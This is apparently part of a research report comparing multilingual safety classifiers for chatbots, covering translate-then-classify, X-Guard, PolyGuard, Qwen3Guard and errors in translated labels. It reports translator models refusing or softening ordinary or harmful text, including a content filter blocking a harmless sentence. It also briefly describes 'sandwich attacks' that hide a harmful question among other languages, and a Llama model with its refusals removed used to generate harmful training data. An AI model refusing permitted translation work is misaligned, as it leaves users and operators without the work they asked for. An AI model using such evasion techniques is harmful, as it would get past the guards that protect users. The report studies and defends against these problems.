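This helps to explain the results of Bell and colleagues. A direct classifier has low recall on unfamiliar data, so translating first can work better even when the translation is rough. Training on matching data raises the direct classifier's recall, and the translation then has to be almost perfect for translating first to do better. In a low-resource language, both direct recall and the share of messages that survive translation are low, so either approach could do better.

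The formula covers only missed harm, so the operator has to set thresholds at which both approaches flag the same share of harmless messages. The figure for intact translations should also come from translated text, because of the mismatch between original and translated English that Artetxe and colleagues described. None of the classifiers that Bell and colleagues used had been trained on translations. To estimate s, an operator could have native speakers check a sample of translated harmful messages.

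### Slurs, sarcasm and mixed languages

Translators often fail on the words that make a message hateful. Chan, Nguyen and Joshi (2024), in *Is Hate Lost in Translation?*, had GPT-3.5 look for hate speech against LGBTQIA+ people, first in the original text and then in its own English translation. Recall was lower on the translations for all three languages.

| Language | Recall on original | Recall on translation |
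|---|---|---|
| Italian | 0.89 | 0.68 |
| Chinese | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Mixed Tamil and English | 0.50 | 0.29 |

Native speakers then examined some of the errors. GPT-3.5 had translated one Italian slur for gay men as "rich man" and another homophobic term as "big bus". A Tamil message used the number 9 as code for calling someone transgender, but GPT-3.5 translated it as telling the person they were "a 9 out of 10". GPT-3.5 also mistook the Tamil for "with a slipper" for a name. A threat to hit someone with a slipper became a sentence about needing to talk to a person called Serpala, leaving no threat for an English classifier to detect.

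Precision hardly changed in Italian and fell slightly in Chinese, so the drop in recall did not come with a smaller share of false alarms in those languages. In the mixed Tamil and English messages, precision rose from 0.28 to 0.35, but the model then missed seven in ten hateful messages.

Training the classifier on translations recovers only part of the loss. Chan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on each version of the data. Its F1 on Italian was 0.84 with the original text and 0.74 with translations. The scores were 0.81 and 0.77 on Chinese, and 0.54 and 0.40 on the mixed messages. GPT-3.5 is an old model, and newer translation systems probably handle slang better, so an operator would likely see smaller losses now.

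Current translation software still loses tone. In *From Native Memes to Global Moderation* (2026), Wang, Ren and colleagues collected memes from six language communities and translated the captions with Google Translate. All seven general models tested, which read both images and text, had lower F1 on the translated captions than on the originals. Sarcasm in Bengali often became a bland statement that the models did not flag, and Arabic dialect and political references became neutral phrases.

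Translation also caused over-flagging. One Arabic meme showed an exaggerated complaint during a couple's argument, which Arabic speakers would read as harmless. Its literal English translation, "You made me hate girls", looked like hatred of women. Native speakers had rated the Arabic-to-English captions an average of 3.75 out of 4 for preserving meaning, so a high average rating does not rule out this kind of error.

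The test's design may explain part of the drop. The researchers translated the captions but left any words inside the images in the original language, so the models received text in two languages. The models could also read the original captions, so direct classification was a stronger alternative to translation than it was for most languages in the study by Bell and colleagues.

Prompting a language model to preserve toxicity when it translates may help with open insults. *Toxicity-Aware Few-Shot Prompting for Low-Resource Singlish Translation* (2025) presents a method of doing this for Singlish, but warns that translation may still lose toxicity that is implicit or depends on context.

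Developers' own tests can miss such losses. *Omnilingual MT* (2026), which presents translation systems for 1,600 languages, reports that a toxicity classifier flagged added toxicity in fewer than 1.5% of translations across 207 languages. The test sentences were harmless, so this result suggests that translation rarely causes over-flagging, but it does not measure how often translation removes harmful content.

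### Translators that refuse

A general language model may refuse to translate a harmful message because of its safety training. This is a serious problem for translate-then-classify because, if the software passes on the refusal as the translation, the English classifier receives a harmless sentence and labels the message safe.

Bell and colleagues used a separate classifier to detect refusals in the output of Llama 3.1. Llama refused far more often in Thai than in any other language. In eight languages, including Amharic, Tamil and Ukrainian, it refused a fraction of one percent of the texts. The low rates in low-resource languages may mean that the model handles those languages too poorly to recognize harmful text.

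The researchers then trained Llama further on translation examples, and refusals fell in every language. Annotators checked a sample of the apparent refusals in five languages and found that the retrained model had translated every one of them. The sample was small, with as few as ten texts in some languages. The check also showed that the refusal detector made mistakes. All the refusals it flagged in Thai and German were real, but only 70% of those in Ukrainian and 40% of those in Arabic were.

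Detection did not always improve when refusals fell. AUC improved in 11 of the 17 languages, mostly well-resourced ones, but the extra training could make detection worse in low-resource languages. Most of those languages already had few refusals, so there was little to gain, and the translation examples may not have covered them well. Bell and colleagues recommend a translation-tuned model only for better-resourced languages.

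Another approach is to tell the model not to refuse. *Neither Here Nor There* (2026), a study of mixed Hindi and English, used a prompt that said the translations were for research on hate speech and told the model to translate every sentence without warnings. Such instructions can increase refusals. In *When the Gold Standard isn't Necessarily Standard*, Nishimwe, Sagot and Bawden (2025) found that Llama 3.1 refused up to 3% of French social-media posts when given a plain request to translate, and up to 8% when given detailed guidelines that included keeping the profanity.

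Some models soften the text instead of refusing, which is harder to detect. Nishimwe and colleagues found that Gemma 2 tended to replace swearing with milder words. For example, it translated a vulgar French complaint about being woken up as "a rough awakening". Telling it to keep profanity restored the vulgarity in that sentence, but sometimes led it to add swear words that were not in the original. The English classifier may therefore miss a softened insult or flag an invented one. Tower, a model built for translation, did not refuse the way Llama did, but it largely ignored instructions about style.

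Models also refuse to translate some harmless text. *MultiSlav* (2025) reports that an older commercial model translated the sentence "When the official arrived, the apartment exploded" from English into Polish, but its content filter blocked the same sentence when the target was Czech. An operator who treated every refusal as proof of harm would block some ordinary messages. Sending refused messages to a direct classifier or a human reviewer would be safer.

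To do this, the software has to recognise a refusal in any language. HaloGuard's developers filtered their translated training data by looking for English refusal phrases. The filter missed a refusal written in Swahili, which entered the data labelled harmless. They switched to a filter based on meaning and, for most languages, added a check for translations that softened or summarised the harmful request.

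### From comments to chatbot guards

Bell and colleagues' results come from comments on social media and discussion pages. Someone asking a chatbot for dangerous instructions may use no insults, and a plain request is probably easier to translate than a slur. Translation could therefore work better for chatbot prompts than for these comments. X-Guard, a chatbot guard with its own translator, provides a more direct test.

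The datasets also differ between languages. Some contain tweets and others discussion-page comments, and some annotators labelled hate speech while others labelled toxicity in general. A higher AUC in Turkish than in Portuguese therefore does not show that translation works better for Turkish. The researchers regard their findings as general trends and make no claims about individual languages.

The classifiers are smaller and older than today's guard models, many of which are trained directly on multilingual data. Better recall on untranslated text raises the break-even point for translation, so the 13 wins probably overstate how often translating first would beat a current guard model. However, translators have also improved, which favors translating first.

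For Urdu, the effect of translation on larger models depends heavily on the translator. Kara-Isitt, Khosla and Swift (2026), in *Unseen Harm*, asked five language models to label posts as hateful, offensive or normal, first in the original and then in each model's own English translation. The label changed for 16% of posts with Gemini 2.5 Flash and for 32% with a small Qwen model. Each model labelled between 2% and 10% of posts as normal in the original but harmful in translation. These figures measure disagreement, so they do not show which label was correct.

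The researchers then repeated the test on 125 posts with two outside translators and the three strongest models. The labels differed from those for the original text in 12% to 15% of cases with Google Translate and 19% to 25% with a small version of NLLB. The two sets of translations led to the same label for only 77% to 86% of posts, so an operator who changes translators should test the whole system again. GPT-4o refused to translate 23 of about 4,500 posts, and the other four models refused six in total.

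Evidence is also lacking on translating first for guards that check the actions of AI agents. Demirkiran and Ernstberger suggest it as a possible remedy for guards that block too many harmless actions in other languages, but did not test it. They found that language had the largest effects in long instructions with several tasks, which also give a translator more opportunities to change the meaning.

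## X-Guard: a guard for chatbots with its own translator

*X-Guard* (Upadhayay and Behzadan, 2025) applies translate-then-classify to a chatbot guard, whereas the 17-language comparison covered small classifiers and online comments. The system translates prompts and responses from 132 languages into English, and a small language model then explains and labels the translation. Upadhayay and Behzadan describe it as a proof of concept that needs more training before production use.

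### One Nepali prompt, from input to label

In one example, a user writes in Nepali that they are lonely and short of money, and asks how to make methamphetamine at home. A language detector splits the message into sentences or shorter chunks and identifies the language of each. The Nepali text then goes to the translation module, a fine-tuned version of the open translation model mBART-50, whereas English text would go straight to the safety model. The English translation is slightly awkward but keeps the loneliness, the need for money and the request.

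The safety model has 3 billion parameters and reads only this English version. It writes a short assessment that the user wants instructions for making an illegal drug, then labels the text unsafe and assigns it to the criminal planning category. This choice is debatable, because X-Guard has a separate category for controlled substances that covers help with making illegal drugs. X-Guard is generally weak at assigning categories, which were fully correct for 54% of English test texts and 37% of texts in other languages.

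### How the researchers made the training data

Upadhayay and Behzadan suspected that ordinary translation models translate harmful text badly because they are trained on little of it. To generate harmful text, they gave harmful prompts from two public collections to a version of Llama with its refusals removed. They used Google's translation service to translate about 39,000 of the responses into 132 languages, producing about 5 million pairs, and then trained mBART-50 to translate them back into English. A dedicated translator like this has no safety training that would make it refuse to translate harmful text, unlike a general chat model.

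The training raised the average BLEU score (which measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100) from 22.6 to 39.7 for languages that mBART-50 already covered and from 3.6 to 19.1 for the rest. Part of the gain may come from learning to reverse Google's style, which real users don't share.

Five judges labelled about 100,000 English texts for the safety model: Llama 3 70B, Qwen2.5 32B, OpenAI's moderation service, Llama Guard 2 and the Llama model without refusals. A text counted as unsafe if at least two of them flagged it. The explanation used in training came from a judge that agreed with the final label. With several judges, no single company's safety policy decides every label, but three of the five are built on Meta's Llama models, and any two of those three are enough to label a text unsafe.

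The two-vote rule also favours labelling texts unsafe. Suppose each judge is wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent. The jury would then label 8% of harmless texts unsafe, but almost no harmful texts safe. Requiring three votes would reduce the share of harmless texts labelled unsafe to about 1%. Real judges share some errors, so five votes are less reliable than this calculation implies. No human annotators checked the jury's labels.

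The safety model first learned to imitate the judges' explanations and labels. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for correct labels, correct categories, the right format and at least three sentences of assessment. The reward did not depend on whether the reasoning was sound, so a fluent explanation is weak evidence that the label is right.

### Accuracy by language

The main test used 500 responses from the Llama model without refusals. The jury labelled them, and Google translated them into the other languages.

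| | English | Other languages |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 97% | 70% |
| Missed harm | 4% | 35% |
| Over-flagging | 1% | 23% |

The texts and the safety model are the same in every language, so translation accounts for the whole 27-point drop. Some of that drop may have come from Google's translation of the texts out of English. Bad translations caused false alarms as well as misses.

About 55% of the test texts are harmful, so a guard that flagged everything would score 55%. X-Guard did no better in Yiddish (51%), Manipuri (54%) and Bambara (54%), and barely better in Chichewa and Twi (both 56%). It scored 57% or 58% in Kurmanji Kurdish, Somali, Samoan and Hausa. Its best scores outside English were in Hindi (85%), Korean and Turkish (both 84%) and Vietnamese (83%). Upadhayay and Behzadan traced the low scores in several languages to specific translation failures. They suspect that extending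 one translator from 50 languages to 132 made it worse overall.

Accuracy was also low for some well-resourced languages, with French (70%) and Spanish (71%) below Swahili (72%) and Tamil (78%). The Spanish BLEU score fell by 3 points after fine-tuning, which might explain part of this, but the translation scores for individual languages seem to come from very little text. Every reported change in the number of edits needed per 100 reference words is a multiple of two-thirds, which is what a sample of 150 words would produce. The accuracy figures come from 500 texts per language, so they are a better guide to where the translator is weak.

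The researchers also ran Llama Guard 3, which reads the original text directly, in the seven other languages that its developers say it supports.

| Accuracy (%) | X-Guard | Llama Guard 3 (8 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 85.0 | 72.8 |
| German | 82.8 | 79.0 |
| Portuguese | 81.6 | 80.2 |
| Thai | 81.0 | 75.0 |
| Italian | 73.1 | 80.4 |
| Spanish | 70.8 | 80.6 |
| French | 70.4 | 87.2 |
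| Average | 77.8 | 79.3 |

X-Guard scored higher in English (97.2% against 92.4%) and slightly lower on average in these seven languages. The test favoured X-Guard because its training data came from the same kinds of text, judges and translation service as the test data.

### Prompts that mix languages

A "sandwich attack" hides a harmful question in one language between harmless questions in others. X-Guard's detector groups neighbouring sentences in the same language and translates each group separately. One test used 100 prompts with this structure, half of them harmful, in Nepali, Persian, Maithili, Arabic and Vietnamese. X-Guard classified 83% of them correctly, compared with 62% for Llama Guard 3. That difference is too large to attribute to chance, even with so few prompts.

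People who code-switch often change language within a sentence, and this test did not cover that. Splitting the text by sentence would help less in such cases, because the detector has to assign one language to a mixed chunk. The detector can also confuse related languages. In the paper's sandwich example, it identified two Maithili questions as Hindi, and the translator merged them into one garbled sentence. The harmful question was in Vietnamese and remained intact after translation.

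A guard can also explain its labels without a translator. *MrGuard* (2025) presents one trained on 30,000 English examples and 6,000 in other languages. Its developers also tested it on code-switched and sandwich prompts.

### Outside tests

In the paper that introduced SEA-Guard, Tasawong and colleagues tested X-Guard on SEA-SafeguardBench. On the general prompts, which are edited translations, X-Guard's AUPRC was 84.0 in English and averaged 80.7 across the seven local languages. Llama Guard 3 scored about ten points higher on both. X-Guard did almost as well in most of the local languages as in English, with the exception of Tagalog, where it scored 68.8. In Burmese, it scored 83.0, one point below its English score, while Llama Guard 3 scored eight points lower in Burmese than in English.

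AUPRC may understate how useful X-Guard is, since models that reason before answering tend to give overconfident scores. At the default threshold, X-Guard had a higher F1 than Llama Guard 3 in Burmese (74.8 against 69.2) and Tamil (79.2 against 78.2), but it flagged a larger share of harmless prompts in both languages (17% against 11% in Burmese and 16% against 11% in Tamil).

X-Guard lost much more ground on native-written prompts.

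| X-Guard's AUPRC on in-the-wild prompts | English version | Local version |
|---|---|---|
| Tagalog | 97.5 | 64.7 |
| Thai | 95.0 | 75.8 |
| Burmese | 98.7 | 85.7 |
| Malay | 95.3 | 91.0 |
| Tamil | 97.2 | 94.4 |
| Indonesian | 97.0 | 95.3 |
| Vietnamese | 98.2 | 96.0 |
| Average | 97.0 | 86.1 |

X-Guard's average drop was 10.9 points, compared with less than 2 for Llama Guard 3. In Tagalog, its over-flagging rose from 1% to 15%, and its F1 implies it caught about three in ten harmful prompts, compared with three in four in English. Thai was one of X-Guard's better languages in the developers' evaluation, which used Google's translations, but its second worst here, which shows how misleading a translated test can be. Unfamiliar local topics can't explain the drop, because X-Guard did well on the English versions of the same prompts.

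Tasawong and colleagues do not report whether they switched on X-Guard's translator, but the results suggest that they did. A small safety model trained on English would be unlikely to do almost as well in Burmese as in English, and Filipino, the standard form of Tagalog, was also the weakest of these seven languages in the developers' own test. If the translator was off, the scores are weak evidence about how well translate-then-classify works.

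On the content-generation prompts, X-Guard scored 42.5 in English and 35.1 in the local languages. Llama Guard 3 scored more than ten points higher than X-Guard in English, so X-Guard would still score lower than Llama Guard 3 even with a perfect translator.

*CourtGuard* (Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues, 2026) also found weaknesses in English. X-Guard's average accuracy on the paper's eight English test sets was 53%, compared with 75% for Llama Guard 3 and 86% for WildGuard. In one set, X-Guard flagged none of the 50 harmful responses. The zero may come from an error in running the model, especially since X-Guard's English F1 on SEA-SafeguardBench was 83. Still, the 97% from the developers' own English test probably overstates how well X-Guard does on other data.

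### What the translator adds

None of these tests shows how much the translator helps, because none reports results for the same safety model on the same messages with and without it. Llama Guard 3 classifies the original messages rather than translations, but it also differs from X-Guard in size, training and definition of harm.

There seem to be few direct comparisons of this kind for language-model guards. The closest is the test by Bell and colleagues, in which a general Llama model judged translated comments more accurately than the originals in six of seven low-resource languages. An operator could run the missing comparison with little effort by sending one guard a few hundred native-written messages per language, first as written and then in translation.

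### Translating only some languages

X-Guard translates everything that isn't English. An operator could instead translate only the languages in which the guard works better on translated text. Choosing the better of X-Guard and Llama Guard 3 for each of the seven languages above would give an average accuracy of about 83%, compared with 79% for Llama Guard 3 alone. The real gain would be smaller, because this estimate uses the same texts to choose the better guard and to measure its accuracy, and the difference in Portuguese is small enough to be chance.

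How much translation could help also depends on the guard. Demirkiran and Ernstberger measured how often, beyond normal variation, guards for AI agents changed their decisions when the user's request was in another language. On this measure, the nine guards with fewer than 13 billion parameters changed an average of 1.5% of decisions in French and 4.4% in Amharic. Gemini 3.8 Flash changed at most one of its 3,660 decisions in each of the five languages, so translating requests for it would add delay and a new source of errors with almost no benefit.

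Translation can also make a guard's errors worse. ShieldAgent, a guard built for agents, blocked 44% of harmless steps when the request was in English, and 4 to 8 percentage points fewer in each of the other languages. Translating those requests into English would probably make it block more harmless steps.

Selective translation depends on identifying the language correctly, and operators should choose which languages to translate based on tests on native-written text. An operator relying on the translated test would have sent Thai through X-Guard's translator.

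### Classifying both versions

Another option is to classify both the original message and its translation, and flag the message if either looks harmful. This can catch slurs that the translator lost and requests that the guard would misclassify in the original language, but it also flags more harmless messages.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 messages are harmful. The guard catches 60% of them in the original language and 76% in translation, and it flags 5% of harmless messages in either version. If its errors on the two versions are independent, the results are as follows.

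| Rule | Harmful messages caught (of 100) | Harmless messages flagged (of 900) |
|---|---|---|
| Original only | 60 | 45 |
| Translation only | 76 | 45 |
| Flag if either is harmful | 90 | 88 |
| Flag only if both are harmful | 46 | 2 |

Flagging on either version catches 14 more harmful messages than translation alone, but nearly doubles the false alarms. In practice, both increases would be smaller because the errors overlap. If the guard can't recognize a local reference, it will miss it in both versions. A fair test would also lower the threshold for the translation alone until it flags 88 harmless messages, because that might catch as many harmful messages with one classification instead of two.

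This rule would flag roughly an extra 2% to 10% of posts, judging by the Urdu study by Kara-Isitt and colleagues. That is the share each model labelled harmful only in translation, rightly or wrongly. The rule is a poor choice when the translator is weak. X-Guard already flagged 23% of harmless non-English texts, and a second classification could only raise that figure.

A language-model guard could also read the original and the translation together and give one label. Upadhayay and Behzadan did not test this. It might need special training, because Demirkiran and Ernstberger found signs that some guards react when a request is in another language and the agent restates it in English.

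### Keeping the original for reviewers

X-Guard's explanations describe the translation, which can differ badly from what the user wrote. In one example, a Maithili speaker says that villagers are suffering and asks how to burn down local government offices. The translation begins with the situation in Gaza, then mentions relocating a family's district office and damaging a building's foundations. X-Guard correctly labelled it unsafe, but a reviewer who saw only the English would not learn that the user was planning arson.

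In another example, a Malayalam speaker complains that rich people are trying to buy local land and calls for killing them before they reach the island. The translation changes who is trying to reach the island, and X-Guard's explanation is then that the speaker wants to kill them to acquire land there. The label is right again, but the reversed motive could matter in an appeal or a report to the police.

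Reviewers therefore need the original message and someone who can read it. They also need the translation that the guard classified, so they can tell whether an error came from the translator or the safety model.

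## PolyGuard and Qwen3Guard: training on translated English data

Developers can translate a guard's training examples once instead of translating every message it receives. The guard then reads each message in the user's language, which avoids the delay of translation and the garbled sentences that X-Guard sometimes had to classify. Translation errors can still end up in the training data, and the guard may learn from them. PolyGuard and Qwen3Guard, two open guards that several later studies use for comparison, both rely on translated data.

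### Where PolyGuard's examples and labels come from

For *PolyGuard* (2025), Kumar, Jain and colleagues built a training set of 1.91 million samples in 17 languages: Arabic, Chinese, Czech, Dutch, English, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Japanese, Korean, Polish, Portuguese, Russian, Spanish, Swedish and Thai. They left out low-resource languages because the models they needed to extend the method were not good enough in those languages.

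About 1.47 million samples are machine translations of WildGuardMix, the English dataset used to train the WildGuard safety classifier. TowerInstruct, a translation model, translated them into the nine languages it supports. NLLB, which covers more languages but produced more bad translations in those nine, translated them into Arabic, Czech, Hindi, Japanese, Polish, Swedish and Thai. The software split each text into pieces, translated each piece without the context of the others, and joined the results.

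The other 0.43 million samples come from LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, two public collections of real conversations between people and chatbots. The most common harm categories in these conversations are sexual content and sex crimes, while those in WildGuardMix are non-violent crime and hate.

Models supplied most of the labels. Llama Guard 3 and GPT-4o each marked the categories of harm in the English samples. Where they disagreed, the researchers used WildGuardMix's existing labels and a label from the largest Llama 3.1 model, which tended to mark more harm than the other two. Each translation kept the label of its English original. GPT-4o alone labelled the real conversations, because Llama Guard 3 did poorly on text in other languages.

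The researchers trained three guards on this data, with 7 billion, 8 billion and 0.5 billion parameters. Most later studies test the 7-billion-parameter guard, which is built on Qwen2.5.

### Human checks of the translations

Kumar and colleagues recruited 191 people online to check 50 translations in each of the 16 languages other than English. Three people rated each translation from 0 to 100, then labelled both the English text and the translation as harmful or safe. The average rating was 81 overall, ranging from 76 for Japanese to 85 for Hindi.

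The majority label for the translation almost always matched the one for the original, with an average Krippendorff's alpha of 0.94. If half of the 50 texts in each language are harmful, one mismatch gives an alpha of 0.96, two give 0.92 and six give 0.76. The published figures therefore correspond to at most two mismatches in each of 15 languages and about six in Japanese. By this estimate, translation changed the label of about 23 of the 800 texts, or 3%.

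The true rate in the training data is probably higher. The same people labelled both versions, so they may have repeated their first answer. The sample also mixed the cheaper training translations with test-set translations that GPT-4o had produced, criticised and revised. The annotators often disagreed about the English originals too, with alpha below 0.5 in every language group, so many of the inherited labels were debatable before translation.

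GPT-4o also rated translations of the test texts by TowerInstruct and NLLB, the two models used to translate the training data. Across TowerInstruct's nine languages, it rated 80% of the prompts but only 34% of the responses as entirely correct. It rated 4% of the prompts and 6% of the responses as bad. The paper gives NLLB's ratings for only one of its seven languages, Hindi, in which 85% of prompts and 75% of responses were rated entirely correct.

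### What the translated data added

The researchers made a test set, PolyGuardPrompts, by translating the test portion of WildGuardMix into the same languages. On its 29,000 samples, the 7-billion-parameter PolyGuard had an F1 of 87.1 for prompts and 74.1 for responses, compared with 68.0 and 65.7 for Llama Guard 3. PolyGuard still had the highest score for prompts in a comparison in *PGuard* (November 2026).

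PolyGuard has an advantage on this test because its training data comes from the same English dataset. Other guards can gain the same advantage by training on PolyGuard's data. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) describes a guard with 0.8 billion parameters trained on about a million of PolyGuard's samples. The guard scored 83.1 on the responses in PolyGuardPrompts, five points above the best competitor, a Qwen3Guard five times its size. The match between the training and test data probably explains part of that lead.

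On tests from other sources, PolyGuard still did worse outside English.

| PolyGuard's F1 | English | Other languages |
|---|---|---|
| RTP-LX (toxic prompts) | 91.3 | 83.2 |
| OpenAI's moderation set | 74.4 | 69.5 |
| MultiJail | 93.9 | 86.4 |
| XSafety | 72.1 | 35.3 |

The XSafety result may reflect the test more than PolyGuard, because nearly every guard in the comparison scored much lower on XSafety and GPT-4o supplied the labels.

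Kumar and colleagues do not break these scores down by language, but they also tested on some single-language datasets. PolyGuard caught 85% of toxic texts in English, 84% in Portuguese and 65% in Ukrainian, which is not one of its 17 languages. It caught only 46% of toxic Thai tweets, even though Thai is one of the 17. The percentages are only loosely comparable because the datasets define toxicity differently and the test did not measure how often PolyGuard flagged harmless texts.

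To see what each kind of data contributed, the researchers trained separate guards on the translations alone, the real conversations alone, and both. These are the results for the 7-billion-parameter version.

| Training data | PolyGuardPrompts (F1) | Four other multilingual sets (F1) | Eight toxicity and safety sets (recall) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translations only | 85.0 | 74.6 | 79.8 |
| Real conversations only | 64.7 | 74.6 | 82.3 |
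| Both | 83.8 | 74.9 | 81.3 |

The guard trained on translations scored 20 points higher on the test from the same source as its training data, but no higher on the outside tests. Training on real conversations worked as well there with less than a third as many samples. For the 8-billion-parameter version, real conversations worked better than translations on both groups of outside tests. Only the smallest guard gained from the translations on all three sets of tests, perhaps because small models start out weaker in other languages.

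This comparison somewhat favours the real conversations. GPT-4o labelled both them and two of the four outside multilingual sets, so a guard trained on its labels would tend to match the answers in those two sets. A guard that flags too much also scores higher on recall. Even so, operators should not expect translated data to produce a 20-point gain on their own traffic.

Kumar and colleagues also tried removing poor translations from the training data, using a classifier they trained to find them. They kept only samples in which it rated both the prompt and the response as accurate. The 7-billion-parameter guard then did worse on most test sets, while the 8-billion-parameter guard did better. The researchers suggest that clumsy translations had prepared the smaller guard for the badly written text in toxicity datasets. But the classifier found only 73% of the bad translations, and 30% of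 the translations it flagged were not bad, so the experiment is weak evidence that translation quality doesn't matter.

### Qwen3Guard and its 119 languages

The Qwen team built Qwen3Guard on its own language models. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Zhao, Yuan et al., 2025) describes a training set of 1.19 million samples. Chinese makes up 27% of it, English 22% and Korean 10%. Indonesian, Russian, Japanese and Arabic have about 5% each, and German, French, Spanish, Portuguese, Italian and Thai about 3% each. All remaining languages together make up 5.6%, or roughly 67,000 samples.

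Much of the data is synthetic. The team divided its safety policy into detailed topics and had language models write prompts for each, often with a required keyword. It also paired harmful prompts with harmless ones of the same form, such as how to make a bomb and how to make a cake, so that the guard wouldn't learn to associate the word "make" with harm. Models trained for safety rarely write harmful answers, so the team generated many of those answers with a model that lacked safety training.

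Several Qwen models then voted on each unlabelled sample. Their combined labels had an F1 above 0.9 on a small human-labelled set. The team translated the data into 15 additional languages with its own model, Qwen-MT, and checked the results with software that detects mixed languages, a language-model judge and manual review of a random sample. Zhao and colleagues do not report how many translations failed these checks or describe a separate check that the safety labels were still correct.

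Qwen3Guard can label text "controversial" as well as "safe" or "unsafe". To create the third label, its developers trained one set of models to be strict and another to be permissive, and marked a sample as controversial when the two sets gave different labels. A larger model then corrected some of the remaining labels. An operator can run Qwen3Guard in strict mode, which treats controversial text as unsafe, or in loose mode, which treats it as safe.

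If the original data was in Chinese and English, translating it into 15 more languages brings the total to 17, so the guard was probably trained on few or no safety examples in about a hundred of the 119 languages it is meant to support. In those languages, it depends on what the underlying Qwen3 model learned from ordinary text. The team's experiments measured the effects of the "controversial" label and the corrected labels, but not of the translations.

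### Scores by language

Neither team trained a version of its guard on only the English examples for comparison. PolyGuard's developers translated the English data used to train WildGuard, so the nearest substitute is to compare those two guards. Zhao and colleagues ran both on the toxic prompts in RTP-LX. The Qwen3Guard scores below are for the 8-billion-parameter version in strict mode.

| F1 on prompts | WildGuard | PolyGuard | Qwen3Guard |
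|---|---|---|---|
| English | 93.9 | 91.2 | 92.1 |
| Chinese | 80.6 | 89.1 | 90.6 |
| Spanish | 80.3 | 89.0 | 88.9 |
| French | 74.8 | 89.4 | 90.8 |
| Italian | 74.6 | 89.3 | 88.0 |
| Russian | 63.9 | 91.3 | 91.9 |
| Japanese | 53.1 | 90.2 | 91.3 |
| Korean | 52.9 | 86.9 | 86.2 |
| Indonesian | 41.5 | 74.6 | 75.3 |
| Arabic | 17.3 | 84.9 | 88.4 |
| 30 other languages (average) | 37.5 | 78.6 | 83.9 |

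PolyGuard leads by 8.5 points in Chinese, 37 in Japanese and almost 68 in Arabic, and trails by less than three in English. Translated data can't be the whole reason for its lead, because it also leads by 33 points in Indonesian, which its developers did not include in that data. The two guards have different base models, and PolyGuard's training set also contains the real conversations.

The benefit was much less even for chatbot responses. On PolyGuardPrompts, PolyGuard scored 77.2 in Arabic, compared with 44.4 for WildGuard. But the two were level at about 72 in Spanish, and WildGuard was slightly ahead in Chinese and Russian. Safety training in English seems to carry over to responses in languages the base model already knows well, without any translated examples.

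Qwen3Guard's scores depend heavily on the mode. Switching from strict to loose lowered its F1 on RTP-LX from 92.1 to 74.8 in English and from 88.4 to 43.5 in Arabic, which means it gave the middle label to many more toxic prompts in Arabic than in English. Zhao and colleagues' averages use whichever mode did better on each benchmark, but an operator has to choose a mode without knowing which will do better. An operator who chose loose mode after testing it in English would miss far more harm in Arabic than in English.

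### How a correct label becomes wrong

Copying an English label to a translation assumes that the translation is exactly as harmful as the original. The simplest failure is a mistranslation, as when "hot-wire a car" became "warm a car" in MultiJail. The translation is harmless but keeps the label "harmful", so a guard trained on it learns to flag harmless questions about warming up a car. A literal translation can also turn a joke into an insult that is still labeled "safe".

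A label can also become wrong even when the translation is perfect. Zhang and colleagues found that some perfectly translated prompts seemed less threatening or less specific to native speakers than the English originals, or had a different level of formality. Laws and customs also differ between countries. A letter criticising the government, like the one to the King of Thailand in SEA-SafeguardBench, is ordinary in many countries.

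Some labels are doubtful even before translation. Zhang and colleagues report that 45 of MultiJail's 315 supposedly harmful prompts were rated benign or mostly harmless. Translating such a prompt into 16 languages produces 16 more doubtful labels.

Measuring how often translation changes a prompt's label is difficult because the labels usually come from a model, which can be wrong. In *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026), Gemma 3 labelled each prompt and its translation separately. The two labels matched for 92.6% of items, and of the prompts it labelled harmful in English, it labelled 6.7% benign in translation. But it agreed with the dataset's labels on only 88.7% of the English prompts, so some of those changes are Gemma 3's mistakes.

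Labels were much less stable in Igbo, a Nigerian language. In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026), an automatic judge gave only 72% of 163 answers to Igbo requests the same label before and after translation. The label changed from safe to harmful in 31 cases and from harmful to safe in 14. The judge may have been more accurate on the translations than on the Igbo, so some of these changes may have been corrections.

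Even a few wrong labels can distort a test. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 translated prompts are labeled "harmful", but 34 of these became harmless in translation. A guard that classified every prompt correctly would have an F1 of 96.5, because those 34 would count as misses. A guard that had learned the same errors from its training data would flag all 34 and score 100. When training and test sets share a source and a translator, a guard can therefore score higher by repeating their errors.

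Developers can remove some of these samples by relabelling the text after translation. *CultureGuard* (2025), for example, kept only samples whose label stayed the same. This method works only as well as the labelling model does in each language.

### Relabelling a translated test in Japanese

*WildGuardTestJP* (Kavumba, Bertolissi and colleagues, 2026) checked inherited labels by asking people to label the translated text. The researchers translated WildGuard's English test set into Japanese with a model that did not refuse harmful text, then had it critique and revise its translations. A second model rated 71 prompts and 111 responses as badly translated. The researchers tried other translators on these and found good replacements for all but 11.

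Seven people then labelled 200 of the translated samples. Their labels matched the English ones for 87.5% of responses but only 79.5% of prompts. Translation may not have caused all of these mismatches, because the annotators of the original English set had disagreed with each other about as much as the Japanese annotators did.

The team also translated WildGuard's training set and used it to train two Japanese guards.

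| F1 on the Japanese test | Prompts | Responses |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 67.1 | 64.3 |
| WildGuard (English training) | 77.3 | 67.1 |
| PolyGuard | 88.5 | 75.0 |
| Qwen3Guard (8 billion, strict) | 87.9 | 77.1 |
| Japanese guard built on Llama 3 | 88.5 | 77.0 |
| Japanese guard built on Sarashina | 88.2 | 78.3 |

All four guards with Japanese training data beat WildGuard by more than ten points on prompts. Focusing on one language added little, since PolyGuard covers 17 languages and did equally well on prompts.

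The scores for prompts look suspiciously high. If no more than half of the prompts are harmful, an F1 of 88.5 means that the guard's label matched the inherited one at least 87% of the time, compared with 79.5% for the human labels. The human figure comes from a small sample, but the difference suggests that the guards have partly learned how WildGuard's creators label prompts, including where Japanese readers would disagree.

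### Eleven languages with native-written cases

The hate-speech test by Sabadin and colleagues avoids inherited labels because native speakers wrote or validated its cases, which come from HateCheck and its multilingual version. For each language, the test includes about 140 hateful statements and at least 418 harmless look-alikes.

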